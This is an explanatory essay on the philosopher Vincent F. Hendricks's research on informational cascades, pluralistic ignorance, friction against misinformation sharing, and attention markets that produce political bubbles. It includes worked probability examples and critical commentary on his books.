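# Vincent F. Hendricks on information bubbles, attention markets and AI misinformation

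## Hendricks's path from the theory of knowledge to the study of bubbles

Vincent F. Hendricks is a Danish philosopher and logician who has been professor of formal philosophy at the University of Copenhagen since 2009. He became known for his work in formal epistemology, which uses logic, probability and game theory to study knowledge and belief. Since about 2010 he has used the same tools to study how groups of mostly sensible people come to believe falsehoods and act on them. He has written most of this later work with others. It first dealt with herd behaviour on the internet, then with the market for attention, and later with the hold that a few technology companies have on public debate and artificial intelligence (AI).

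According to his University of Copenhagen CV, Hendricks took his PhD at Copenhagen in 1997 and the higher Danish doctorate, the dr.phil., at Aalborg in 2004. He taught at Roskilde University from 2000 to 2009, the last three years as professor, and edited *Synthese*, a journal of epistemology and philosophy of science, from 2005 to 2015. In 2015 he became director of a new Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS) in Copenhagen. The centre's subject seems far from that of his early work, which is about how a single inquirer gets to the truth.

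### Knowing something in the limit

In the preface to *The Convergence of Scientific Knowledge* (2001), Hendricks recalls coming across formal learning theory as a visiting doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1995–96. It is the mathematical study of which questions a method can answer when the evidence arrives piece by piece and never runs out. He combined it with epistemic logic, the logic of statements such as "she knows that p", and called the combination modal operator epistemology.

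It addresses the old problem of induction. One black raven is enough to prove the claim "There is a black raven." One white raven would refute "All ravens are black," but no number of black ones can prove it, because the next bird might be white. In *Limiting Skepticism*, Hendricks and Symons (2011) therefore distinguish two ways of arriving at an answer. An inquirer converges with certainty if she reaches the answer and can announce that she has. She converges in the limit if she eventually settles on an answer and never changes it again, even though she may not know when she has reached that point.

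Their example has two inquirers. The bold one conjectures that all ravens are black on seeing the first black raven, and keeps to this unless a raven of another colour turns up. The cautious one asserts only what the evidence entails, so she says nothing until she meets such a raven. If one turns up, both learn for certain that not all ravens are black. If every raven is black, the bold inquirer is right from the first bird on, while the cautious one never reaches an answer. Only the bold method arrives at the truth in either case, because it risks being wrong for a while.

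Hendricks (2010), in *Agency and Interaction in Formal Epistemology*, a set of lecture slides, gives the exact definition. A possible world is a pair, consisting of an infinite stream of evidence and the stage n that inquiry has reached. A discovery method takes the finite stretch of evidence so far and returns a hypothesis. The inquirer knows a hypothesis h at stage n if two conditions hold:

- h is true at n and at every later stage;
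- in every possible world that shares the evidence up to n, the method's conjecture entails h at n and at every later stage.

Taken literally, this definition is very demanding. One possible stream of evidence begins with a hundred black ravens and then a white one, at which point the bold inquirer drops her conjecture. She counts as knowing only if something rules out such streams as irrelevant. Hendricks calls this "forcing", a word he borrowed from set theory, and in his 2006 book *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* he argues that most theories of knowledge do it in some form. Arló-Costa praised the book warmly in a review but pointed out that the theories differ a good deal in what they exclude, and that Hendricks obscures some of these differences by describing them all in terms of the same possible worlds. That worry seems fair, because the definition is precise about convergence but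 leaves the choice of relevant possibilities to whoever applies it.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had also objected to convergence results in general on the more practical ground that people want correct beliefs within a human lifetime. Hendricks and Symons reply that the sceptic claims knowledge is impossible, and that when humanity dies out has no bearing on that claim. This answers the sceptic, but it is less help to a voter or an investor who has to decide this week and will probably rely on what other people seem to think.

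### When the evidence is other people

Epistemic logic supports the idea that one inquirer can gain knowledge from another who has it. In the 1960s, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka asked whether Anna knows something if she knows that Bo knows it. On the standard account, she does. Hendricks saw that this is less obvious when knowing means following a method that converges, because Anna and Bo may use different types of method. Bo's may produce hypotheses from evidence, while Anna's may only judge whether hypotheses given to her are true or false. Hendricks proved that each type can imitate the other. For example, Anna's method can return "true" exactly when Bo's conjecture entails the hypothesis, and it will then settle no later than his does.

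In *Knowledge Transmissibility and Pluralistic Ignorance* (2010), Hendricks applied this to pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group privately doubt something but wrongly think that the others accept it. One of his examples is a new philosophy class in which each student is lost, sees nobody asking a question and concludes that the rest are following. The formal remedy is a public announcement. Suppose nobody in the group knows a proposition h, and someone truthfully tells them all that a particular person knows it. Everyone then comes to know h, provided each of them can imitate that person's method.

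The group needs a real knower, a true announcement and the ability to follow the knower's reasoning, and in practice it will often have none of these. People still copy one another without them, and may then pass on an error. Hendricks closed the 2010 slides with a list of topics he recommended to doctoral students, including polarisation, false rumours and informational cascades (sequences in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them). The list resembles the contents of the book he published four years later with Pelle G. Hansen, a behavioural researcher at Roskilde.

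Hendricks's later work keeps returning to a few concepts from that book. One is the public signal, an act that everyone can see, such as a purchase, a like or a share, from which others infer what the actor believes. The second edition of *Infostorms* (Hendricks and Hansen 2016) opens with an experiment that Muchnik and colleagues published in *Science* in 2013. The researchers followed 101,281 comments over five months on a news site where users rate one another's comments. Each comment automatically received an upvote, a downvote or, for comparison, no vote. The first reader of a comment with one fake upvote was 32% more likely to add another than the first reader of an untouched comment, and the upvoted comments had ratings 25% higher on average. The fake votes were unrelated to quality, so quality cannot explain the gap. However, a person rating a comment has very little at stake, and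 the experiment leaves open how far a stranger's vote would sway someone spending money or voting in an election.

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager writes to ten employees separately that a meeting has moved to noon, all ten know, but none can be sure that the other nine do. If she says it aloud with all ten in the room, it becomes common knowledge. A public signal on a busy website works the same way, but it only makes people's actions common knowledge, not their reasons. When ten thousand people have liked a post, everyone looking at the counter knows this and knows that others can see it too. Nobody can tell from the counter why those people liked the post, or how many of them relied only on the counter.

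The economist Herbert Simon remarked in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so a world rich in information is short of attention. An attention economy is a market in which companies capture, measure and sell scarce human attention, mostly to advertisers. In *Attention Economics and Fake News*, a lecture at his university's annual commemoration, Hendricks (2017) spoke of an information market with both prime and defective products.

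The defective products include misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whatever the intent, and disinformation, which is content that someone spreads in order to deceive. A woman who passes on a forged quotation because she believes it is spreading misinformation, whatever the forger intended. The distinction matters for Hendricks because people who are all honest can still mislead one another by herding.

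### The centre, and what it meant by a bubble

The first edition of *Infostorms* came out in February 2014. A year later the Carlsberg Foundation, the research foundation behind the Danish brewery, granted Hendricks 1.92 million euros over five years to set up CIBS, largely because of the book's research agenda. The centre started work in September 2015.

In the University of Copenhagen's *New Centre for Information and Bubble Studies* (2015), Hendricks explained the centre's name by comparison with financial bubbles, in which assets trade far above their fundamental value. He proposed that opinions, social status, political issues and even scientific topics can overheat in the same way. The centre was to look for ways to counter malignant bubbles, such as unjustified Twitter storms, and to encourage benign ones, for instance in public health.

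Hendricks's bubbles differ from the "filter bubble", a phrase that the American activist Eli Pariser made popular in 2011. In a filter bubble, an algorithm fits someone's search results and news feed to her tastes, so that other views stop reaching her. In Hendricks's kind of bubble, people can see everything, including one another, and still put more attention or conviction into something than it merits. Showing people the other side's news might therefore help with a filter bubble, but it would do little to change an opinion that everyone holds because they see everyone else holding it.

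One weakness of the financial comparison is that analysts can at least estimate what a share is worth from the profits behind it, but nobody has a comparable measure for an opinion. The phrase "benign bubble" is also odd if a bubble is overpriced by definition. Because "bubble" is applied to house prices, bullying and public health campaigns, it may cover several different mechanisms.

The centre's own projects were narrower. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New PhDs at MCC* (2017), Mads Vestergaard's doctoral project was on political bubbles in digital media, and Joachim Wiewiura's was on misinformation and the contrast between public signals and public opinion. The first annual conference, in February 2017, was called *The Economics of Post-Factual Democracy*.

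It is unclear whether CIBS still exists in 2026 as more than a title. In December 2015 Hendricks told the University of Copenhagen that he intended to keep attracting money and hoped the faculty would eventually adopt the centre as its own. The original five years ended in 2020. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Vincent F. Hendricks*, a speaker biography for a 2026 event, still lists him as director. But his department's website at the University of Copenhagen lists four research centres without CIBS among them, and the university's announcement of his latest book describes him only as a professor. The funded research group has probably wound down, with only the name still in use. Hendricks has continued to work on the subject. In 2025 he and four co-authors published a paper on friction, a small obstacle or delay added to sharing, as a way to curb misinformation.

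### The books, from *Infostorms* to *Zero-Sum Empire*

*Infostorms* (2014, with a heavily revised second edition in 2016) explains how public signals can set off sudden mass movements of opinion or behaviour. *Reality Lost* (2019), written with Vestergaard, argues that a market for attention produces political bubbles and can end in a post-factual democracy, where misleading narratives become the basis for opinion, debate and legislation. In *The Ministry of Truth* (2022), Hendricks and Mehlsen, a specialist in digital media, turn to the large technology companies and their control over what people pay attention to.

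With the trilogy *Zero-Sum Empire*, Hendricks returned to writing alone and to the individual as his subject. The first volume, *Whataboutmeism*, appeared in February 2025. The University of Copenhagen's *WHAT ABOUT ME ISM* (2025) summarises it as an attack on a form of egoism that treats life as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain must be another's loss. For example, when a colleague gets a promotion, the onlooker first thinks "what about me?" Hendricks blames a habit of confusing autonomy with egoism, and groupthink with democracy. One might add that the onlooker is also wrong to see the promotion as a loss, unless only one was available.

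Two more books followed in the spring of 2026. *Olie og vand* ("Oil and Water"), a collection of essays with Mikkel Møller-Sørensen, contends that liberal democracy and the technology industry's ambitions are incompatible. *Sucker Nation*, the second volume of the trilogy, came out in April and asks why intelligent people stay in systems they know are exploiting them. According to the University of Copenhagen's announcement of the book, Hendricks divides the players into hustlers, who exploit other people's trust and engagement, and suckers, who supply it. These are positions in a game, and the same person may hold either on different days. In his account, suckers stay because they lack common knowledge. Each may see through the game, but none knows whether the others are also ready to leave, and anyone who leaves alone ends up worse off.

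Suppose staying on a platform is worth 1 to each user whatever the others do, and leaving is worth 2 if the others leave too and 0 if they don't. A user who thinks the others will leave with probability p expects 2p from leaving, so she leaves only if p is above one half. Learning that the platform exploits her does not raise p. Learning that the others feel exploited too may not raise it much, because each of them is also guessing whether the rest will leave.

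So far this supports Hendricks, but in this example common knowledge of everyone's discontent would still not be enough. If everyone expects the others to stay, staying remains the best choice for each person, even when every grievance is public. They need common knowledge that the others will leave, which requires something like a date and a promise people believe. Hendricks's point that insight alone does not free anyone still holds, but getting out is harder than a lack of common knowledge might suggest.

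The third volume, *Nobody Cares: The Philosophy of Indifference*, is due in 2027, according to the University of Copenhagen. For now, the trilogy's subtitle, *From Egoism to Mass Indifference*, is the only hint of where Hendricks means to take the argument.

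## How sensible people come to share an error

People caught up in an infostorm, the kind of sudden mass movement Hendricks and Hansen named their book after, need not be stupid or gullible. In an earlier *Metaphilosophy* article, Hansen, Hendricks and Rendsvig (2013) described three processes that "track truth imperfectly": informational cascades, pluralistic ignorance and belief polarisation. In each, a group can go wrong even though its members behave more or less sensibly.

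Hendricks and Hansen define knowledge as true information acquired through a reliable process, a standard that comes from Hendricks's earlier work. A crowd may therefore pass on a true claim without knowing that it is true, if it would have passed on a false one just as readily.

### Informational cascades

*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates how a cascade works with a classroom game. A teacher presents an urn that holds either two blue balls and one yellow or two yellow and one blue, with equal probability. One at a time, students draw a ball, look at it, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. The others hear the guess but never see the ball. Each ball drawn has the majority colour with probability 2/3.

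The first student has seen only her own ball, so she announces its colour. The second can infer her ball from her guess. If his has the same colour, he repeats her guess. If not, the evidence is evenly split, and we can assume he announces the colour of his own ball. Either way, the class can tell what he drew.

Suppose both said blue and the third student draws yellow. She has evidence of two blue balls and one yellow. The chance of that sequence is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27 if the urn is mostly blue, and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/27 if it is mostly yellow. The urn is therefore twice as likely to be mostly blue, a probability of 2/3, so she says blue. But she would also have said blue if she had drawn a blue ball, so the fourth student learns nothing from her guess. He is in the same position as she was, and so is every later student.

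The first two students both draw the wrong colour with probability 1/9 and the right one with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they draw different colours, their evidence cancels out, and the third student is in the same position as the first. A wrong cascade is therefore a quarter as likely as a right one, and the class ends up in a wrong cascade 1 time in 5. By the time ten students have guessed, a cascade has begun in about 98% of cases.

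None of these students has reasoned badly. A student who trusted only her own ball would be wrong 1 time in 3, and copying improves her chances. But the class as a whole does poorly given what its members have seen. If 101 students showed their balls instead of announcing guesses, the majority colour would be wrong less than once in a thousand games. In a cascade, the students have the same evidence, but their guesses reveal almost none of it to the others.

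The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind in 1992. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch independently published another the same year. In their version, people toss a coin when the evidence is even. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for that version, which puts the chance of a wrong cascade at 2 in 7. This is higher than 1 in 5 because the second student sometimes agrees with the first only by the toss of a coin.

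The order in which people act can determine the group's answer. Two blue balls followed by two yellow ones lead everyone to say blue, while the same four balls in the opposite order lead everyone to say yellow. Expertise can make things worse. Suppose the first student's evidence is right 68% of the time and everyone else's 67%. The second student should then defer to her even when his own evidence conflicts with hers, and so should everyone after him. The whole class then relies on her evidence alone and is wrong 32% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the senior judges from swaying the rest.

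Hendricks gives an example from online shopping in *Information technology amplifies irrational group behavior* (2013), a University of Copenhagen news release. In the film *Sex and the City*, the main character reads from a book called *Love Letters of Great Men*, which did not exist. When fans looked for it on Amazon, the site suggested an old book called *Love Letters of Great Men and Women*, and many of them bought it. Amazon's computers then started pairing the book with *Sex and the City* merchandise, and it sold in great numbers.

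Only the later part of this story looks like a cascade. The search engine misled each of the first buyers separately, so they weren't copying anyone. Customers who later saw the book on the bestseller list, or next to the film's merchandise, may well have taken other people's purchases as a sign that it was the right one. But in the economists' sense, a cascade requires people to ignore contrary evidence of their own, and it is unclear whether these customers had any.

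Bikhchandani and colleagues cite cases that fit better. Some patients waiting for a transplant turn down a good kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue refused it. Those patients may have had reasons that applied only to them, but patients further back see only the refusals. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several separate online music markets in which people could see what others had downloaded. A song's rank in one market was a poor guide to its rank in another. If quality alone had decided the rankings, they should have been much more alike.

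### Whether people really behave this way

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the urn game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Each session had six students and fifteen rounds. The experimenters threw a die to choose between two urns, which held balls in the same two-to-one proportions as above. The students drew in random order, looked at their ball in private and announced a guess, earning two dollars if they were right. In 56 rounds the earlier guesses favoured one urn strongly enough for a cascade to be possible, and one formed in 41 of those rounds (73%). Hung and Plott later replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades*.

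Most of these students copied at the right moments, but they may not have reasoned as the theory supposes. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and concluded that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than the theory did. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 cascade experiments and looked at situations where participants should have followed the others against their own evidence. In those situations, they earned on average only 53% of what they could have, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

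In the laboratory, people seem to copy others less than they should, which is awkward for *Infostorms*, whose chapter on cascades has "lemmings" in its title. The setting may explain some of this. A participant in an urn game has just seen evidence of her own and knows exactly how reliable it is. Someone who comes across a claim about vaccines on her phone often has no evidence of her own, so she has less reason to doubt what the crowd believes.

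The theory also implies that cascades are fragile. Suppose two students have said blue and fifty more have copied them. The next student then shows the whole class a yellow ball. The fifty copied guesses added no evidence, so the public evidence is now two blue balls against one yellow. A student who then draws yellow counts two of each and goes with her own ball, so guesses again reveal what people drew.

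Experiments with long sequences of decisions support this. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) found that cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, and that when a new one reversed the old, it usually switched to the correct answer. One likely reason is the stubbornness that costs participants money, since anyone who sticks to her own ball reveals it to the rest. Peres and colleagues proved that a crowd needs only a few such people. In their model, each person has some probability of ignoring the others and announcing her own signal. The others know that probability, but not who has done so. The best probability is lower for people later in the queue. With a two-to-one urn, it is roughly 35 divided by a person's place in the queue, or about 3.5% for the thousandth person. At these probabilities, the chance of error falls towards zero as the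 queue grows.

So a large crowd should not stay wrong for long if some of its members think for themselves and the others can see what they decide. That second condition often fails online. In the urn game, everyone hears each student's guess, whether it is yellow or blue. But someone who doubts a post and scrolls on leaves no public trace, while everyone who shares it adds to its share count. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the original claim, and they have to believe it. I therefore expect cascades to last longer on social media than in the laboratory, although these experiments can't settle that.

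### Pluralistic ignorance and the bystander effect

In a cascade, people draw correct conclusions about those who went before them. In pluralistic ignorance, they are wrong about one another. The silent classroom from Hendricks's 2010 paper shows how this comes about:

1. A lecturer finishes a difficult argument and asks whether there are any questions. Every student is lost.
2. Each of them is unsure whether the fault lies with the argument or with her, and waits a moment to see if anyone else will ask.
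3. Because they are all waiting, nobody asks.
4. Each student knows that her own silence comes from embarrassment, but takes the silence of the others to mean that they understood.
5. Asking now seems more embarrassing than before, so she stays quiet, and the lecturer moves on.

The mistake is in the fourth step, and it can be large. Suppose a student has twenty classmates and thinks it equally likely that all of them are lost and that all of them understand. She also believes that a lost student would speak up with probability 1/5. If all twenty were lost, the chance of complete silence would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%, so when nobody speaks she should be about 99% sure that they all understand. But if lost students never speak up first, silence is certain in both cases and is not evidence for either. Her inference is valid, and the error comes entirely from her wrong estimate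 of how other people behave.

Whether she is irrational depends on where she got that estimate. Being lost and silent herself gives her some reason to suspect that others are too. However, Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen, who study pluralistic ignorance using formal epistemology, argue that it can arise even among perfectly rational people. In *Weathering the Infostorm*, a review of the first edition of *Infostorms*, D'Alfonso summarizes the book's contrast as pluralistic ignorance coming from too little information and cascades from too much information or choice. That is a little too neat, since the students in the urn cascade have only one ball each. In both cases, people can see what others do but not why.

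In the bystander effect, any given witness is less likely to help a person in need when more witnesses are present. Pluralistic ignorance offers one explanation. A man slumps on a bench, and each passer-by wonders whether he is ill or asleep. They glance at one another while trying not to look alarmed, see only calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. *Pluralistic ignorance in the bystander effect* (Rendsvig, 2014) gives a formal account of how this leads to inaction. Social psychologists also explain the effect by diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone can see that the man is ill but expects somebody else to call an ambulance. Saying aloud that he is ill would help in the first situation, but in the second it would be better to point at one person and ask her to call.

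Hendricks and Hansen apply the idea to cyber-bullying through the case of Amanda Todd, a 15-year-old Canadian girl who died by suicide in 2012 after online blackmail and bullying. Witnesses to online abuse can rarely tell how many others are watching or whether anyone has reported it privately, so they have even less information than witnesses in a street. The bystander effect can explain only why others failed to step in. It doesn't explain the actions of the man a court later convicted of extorting her, or of some of her tormentors, who took an active part.

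### Whether technology makes it worse

Belief polarisation starts with discussion, after which a group may hold a more radical view than its members did before. One reason Hendricks gives is that people want to look good to the group, so they take a position slightly beyond what they think is the average. Suppose ten people are all at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants to be half a point above the average. Once they have all moved, the average is 6.5, and anyone who still wants to stand out has to move again. Hendricks thinks online forums make this worse because they show their members only what already fits their views.

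People copied each other, kept quiet and egged each other on long before the internet. Hansen and colleagues add the hypothesis that information technology amplifies all this. This is plausible, since a counter can show millions of people the same signal within hours. But D'Alfonso complained that the book contains no detailed study of how the technology causes infostorms, and pointed out that people sometimes act from moral motives that an analysis of their information leaves out. The first complaint is fair, because the examples show that herding happens online but not that the internet has made it more common or more harmful.

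### Making it harder to share

Hendricks, Laura Jahn and Rasmus Rendsvig in Copenhagen later worked with Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University on a study that models a platform in more detail. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn et al., 2023) examines whether friction would improve what people share.

They simulated a network of 1,000 users, a few of whom had very many followers. At each turn, a user is equally likely to write a new post or to share one of the 15 latest posts in her feed. Every post has two scores between 0 and 1, one for quality, such as accuracy, and one for how engaging it is. The researchers drew the two scores independently and made low ones more common, so new posts have an average quality of one third. At first, users respond only to how engaging a post is, so they are twice as likely to share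 a post with an engagement score of 0.8 as one with a score of 0.4.

The researchers then added friction. A user who was about to share something had a certain probability of meeting a prompt, such as a quiz, and giving up. In some runs the prompt also taught her something, which gave her a certain probability of choosing by quality instead of engagement on later occasions. The team ran each combination of the two probabilities 50 times.

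Friction alone reduced the number of posts but did not improve their quality. When the prompt stopped 10% of attempted shares and the lesson worked half the time, average quality reached about 0.41. When the lesson always worked, it reached about 0.47, an increase of more than a third. Stopping more than 10% of shares brought no further gain, and heavy friction lowered quality again because it kept users who had learned to choose well from sharing anything. The researchers also measured how closely a post's popularity matched its quality, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The best value was 0.139, so popularity remained a poor guide to quality.

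Some of these results follow directly from the assumptions. The prompts stop good and bad posts equally often, so friction alone could hardly have raised the average. The researchers assumed that the lesson works, and in the model it never wears off. Its permanence helps explain why so little friction is enough. A user who meets a prompt on 5% of her turns has more than a 99% chance of having met one after a hundred turns. The simulation does show how far individual users' better choices can spread through a network, and that too many obstacles hinder that spread. It cannot show that a quiz teaches real people to recognise quality, or that they won't click through it.

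*Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) reports some evidence from real people. In an online experiment, some participants had to explain why a headline was true or false before saying whether they would share it. They were less willing than a comparison group to share false headlines, and just as willing to share true ones. This is encouraging, but the participants only said what they would share, and they had to think about the truth of that same headline. The quiz that Jahn and colleagues propose would ask about the platform's community standards in general, which is a less direct way to make someone doubt a particular post.

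Platforms have also tried adding friction to sharing. According to Jahn and colleagues, WhatsApp limited forwarding a message to five contacts at a time, and Twitter had limited success asking users to add a comment before sharing a post. Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, report good results from visible friction on sharing in Facebook's News Feed, though this is the company's account of its own product.

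Friction works better against cascades than against pluralistic ignorance. If a prompt makes people consult their own judgement before they share, each share gives others more information, as a student's guess does when she bases it on her own ball. In the silent classroom, though, students already find it too hard to speak up. A platform that put the same quiz in front of its reply or report button might make the silence worse.

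The journal version of the study came out in *npj Complexity* in 2025. In the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* (2025), Jahn and Hendricks said they next wanted to test the idea in real-world settings, preferably with a large platform and otherwise on a simulated one. They expect a light version to have little effect on how much people use a platform. Companies may still hesitate, because platforms often put efficiency first to maximise engagement and advertising revenue, as Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out in *The case against efficiency* (2026).

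## How a market for attention produces political bubbles

In *Reality Lost*, Hendricks and Vestergaard (2019) also start from the platforms' dependence on advertising to explain how a democracy could come to make laws based on falsehoods. They argue that selling attention rewards news media for conflict and entertainment. This in turn rewards politicians who supply both, and public debate drifts away from the problems it is meant to solve.

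### Who sells attention, and who buys it

Project Gutenberg offers more than 53,000 free books, which would take 145 years to read at one a day. Everyone has roughly the same amount of attention to spend each day and cannot save it for later like money, so an hour spent on one story is unavailable for any other.

The American law professor Tim Wu calls businesses that gather attention and resell it "attention merchants". Hendricks and Vestergaard trace the trade back to Benjamin Day, who launched *The New York Sun* in 1833 at one cent, when established papers cost six. (They name *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* among those papers, though neither existed yet.) A cent did not cover the cost of a copy. Day's real customers were the advertisers, to whom he sold his readers' attention. He filled the paper with crime stories, and in 1835 he ran a series about a race of bat people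 on the Moon.

If a copy costs two cents to produce and sells for one, and advertisers pay another cent and a half for each reader, Day makes half a cent per copy. A true story that sells 10,000 copies earns him $50, and a false one that sells 30,000 earns him $150. Whether a story is true affects his profit only if readers who feel cheated stop buying the paper. That risk restrained Day somewhat, because he needed readers to come back the next morning, but it hardly restrains a website that needs each visitor to click only once.

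Day sold every advertiser access to the same readers. Google and Facebook record what each user searches for, reads and likes, so an advertiser can pay to reach only the people most likely to respond. The retailer Target worked out which customers were pregnant, hoping to win them over before they started buying nappies. Data brokers have sold lists of people with dementia or gambling addictions, whom dishonest sellers might easily exploit.

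Political campaigns buy the same service. Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, took data from up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent and offered to fit political advertisements to each voter's personality. Hendricks and Vestergaard find this chilling, but most of their evidence that the targeting worked comes from people who were selling it. The firm may have been able to identify anxious voters but unable to change how they voted.

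### Why the news media cover what they dislike

News media compete for the same hours of people's attention. "Media logic" is the set of rules, often unspoken, by which journalists decide what makes a good story. Hendricks and Vestergaard describe it as a mixture of journalistic ideals, commercial interest and the demands of the medium, such as television's need for pictures. The mixture varies between newsrooms, and commercial interest tends to dominate in those funded entirely by advertising.

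Their main example is the 2016 American election. Most large newspapers endorsed Hillary Clinton, and even Fox News fell out with Trump for a time, yet he received far more coverage than any other candidate. Leslie Moonves, then head of CBS, said the campaign "may not be good for America, but it's damn good for CBS". He later said he had been joking.

A channel that disapproved of Trump still had good reason to show him. Suppose two channels have a million viewers each, and 400,000 of either channel's viewers will switch if only the other one is showing a Trump rally. If the rival covers policy instead, showing the rally raises a channel's audience to 1.4 million. If the rival shows the rally, showing it too keeps the audience at a million instead of 600,000. Whatever the other does, each channel does better by showing the rally. Both end up with the audience they started with, and viewers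 get less coverage of policy.

Social media add to this pressure, since anyone can publish there without passing an editor. Hendricks and Vestergaard cite Berger and Milkman (2012), who found that articles that arouse anger, fear or awe spread further than articles that make people sad. Although anyone can publish, a small number of accounts and stories still get most of the attention. Politicians can now post a message instead of giving an interview, and journalists then report it as news.

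Humprecht and Esser (2017), whose work the book also cites, compared six countries and found a more varied online news agenda where public service media were stronger. Six countries are too few to show that public broadcasting causes the variety, but the finding suggests that stronger public service media may be worth investigating as a remedy. This is the closest the book comes to offering one. In *Praise and circus while democracy dies*, Ny Tid's reviewer of the Danish original, *Fake News* (2017), valued its explanation of the problem but found no clue to how it could be reversed.

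### When attention outruns substance

Politicians who know what editors want can supply it. Hendricks and Vestergaard borrow a distinction from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that investors forecast what an asset will yield over its lifetime, while speculators forecast the psychology of the market. In this sense, a politician invests when she finds out whether a policy would solve a problem and speculates when she proposes whatever will get on the news.

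In a financial bubble, an asset's price far exceeds its fundamental value, which is the return an owner could expect from keeping it. By analogy, in a political bubble, a political item gets far more media attention than its political substance justifies. An item has substance if it represents a real problem in society, which people can then debate and act on.

| | Financial bubble | Political bubble |
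|---|---|---|
| Asset | A share, a house, a tulip bulb | A news item |
| Price | Money | Amount of attention |
| Fundamental value | Expected long-run return | Political substance |
| Investors | Buyers | Politicians, media and their audiences |
| Speculator's return | Profit on resale | Visibility, support, advertising revenue |
| Bursting | The price collapses and late buyers lose money | Attention moves elsewhere |

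Hendricks and Vestergaard state the first three rows explicitly, and the next two follow from their examples. They say little about how a political bubble bursts.

One of their cases is the Danish "jewellery law" of 2016, which let the authorities confiscate refugees' valuables. It caused outrage and made headlines around the world, but the police used it four times in its first year. Another rule in the same package of laws affected people's lives far more but got little attention. It made some refugees wait up to three years before they could apply to bring their families to Denmark.

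Hendricks and Vestergaard class such measures as "signal legislation", a term they take from the Danish legal scholar Thomas Elholm. A signal law is meant mainly to show where its sponsors stand, and they have no real interest in its consequences and often none in the size of the problem. Four confiscations do not prove that the jewellery law had no effect. If it was meant to deter refugees from coming, it could have worked without the police ever using it, and finding out would require studying the number of arrivals.

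The outrage was useful to the law's supporters. As Hendricks and Vestergaard point out, a politician can look stronger to her own side the angrier she makes the other. This makes a political bubble harder to deflate than a financial one. Investors who think a share is overpriced can push its price down by betting against it, but a columnist who writes that the jewellery law is a distraction adds to the attention it gets.

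The false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States shows how little disproof may achieve. Trump promoted it for years. Obama produced his birth certificate in 2011, but the bubble did not burst. Some people declared the certificate a forgery, and in a 2015 poll 19% of Americans still thought it at least partly true that Obama was not a legitimate citizen. Trump dropped the claim in September 2016 and won the presidency two months later. When a financial bubble bursts, someone is left holding worthless shares. In this case the public lost time it could have spent on something else, and Trump, the speculator, kept his gains.

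### Recognising a bubble before it bursts

Without an agreed measure of what an issue is worth, anyone can say a cause they dislike gets too much attention. Hendricks and Vestergaard admit that parties rank problems differently. In Denmark the left worries more about equality and the right about high taxes. They reply that nearly everyone accepts unemployment, crime, immigration and domestic violence as real problems. But agreeing that a problem is real does not settle how much attention it should get, and the sponsors of the jewellery law could say they were dealing with immigration.

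Their distinction between investment and speculation offers a better reply. One can ask whether the people promoting an issue have tried to find out what it is worth. When Danish politicians proposed banning face veils in public, the most recent investigation, from 2009, had estimated that 100 to 200 women wore them. Danish law already allowed up to four years in prison for forcing someone to cover her face. Anyone could have checked before the vote whether the sponsors had a newer count or an estimate of what the ban would do. This test requires no agreement about values, but it is unfair to laws that rest on principle, such as a ban on torture, which a parliament can pass without first estimating how many torturers there are.

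Another approach is to compare two items in the same package and ask what someone would have to believe to find the coverage proportionate. Suppose newspapers ran nine articles on the jewellery for every one on family reunification, and 1,000 refugees had to wait for their families. That makes 2.25 articles for each of the four confiscations and 0.001 for each refugee kept waiting, so the coverage would be proportionate only if a confiscation were 2,250 times as serious as the delay. Some people would reject this calculation because they think a state disgraces itself by taking refugees' valuables even once. Most others would probably agree that the newspapers focused on the wrong clause.

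These tests can identify flagrant cases, but they are less useful when a subject has only just begun to attract attention. In *Ud af ængsteligheden og ind i analysen*, a review of the Danish original, Pedersen (2018) objected that Hendricks and Vestergaard overlook movements such as Black Lives Matter and #MeToo, which used the same platforms to bring neglected experiences into public debate. #MeToo quickly drew enormous attention and led to changes in trade unions and workplaces, so it was probably not a bubble by the book's definition, though nobody could have been sure of that in its first week. Hendricks and Vestergaard do grant that new voices can enrich debate, but only if the new media respect journalistic ideals. A hashtag under which thousands of people tell their own stories hardly meets that condition, but it may still direct attention to a real problem.

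### From true statements to fake news

Advertisers pay the same whether the page beside their advertisement is true or false. Hendricks and Vestergaard therefore grade the content in this market on a scale of information quality.

| Zone | Kind of information | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True statements | Verified facts |
| 2 | Doctored statements | Slanted framing, exaggeration, omission, cherry-picking |
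| 2 | Undocumented statements | Rumours, which may be true or false |
| 3 | False statements | They contradict the facts |
| 3 | Lies | The speaker intends the falsehood |
| 3 | Bullshit | The speaker hides his purpose and does not care what is true |
| 3 | Fake news | It imitates journalism for some other purpose |

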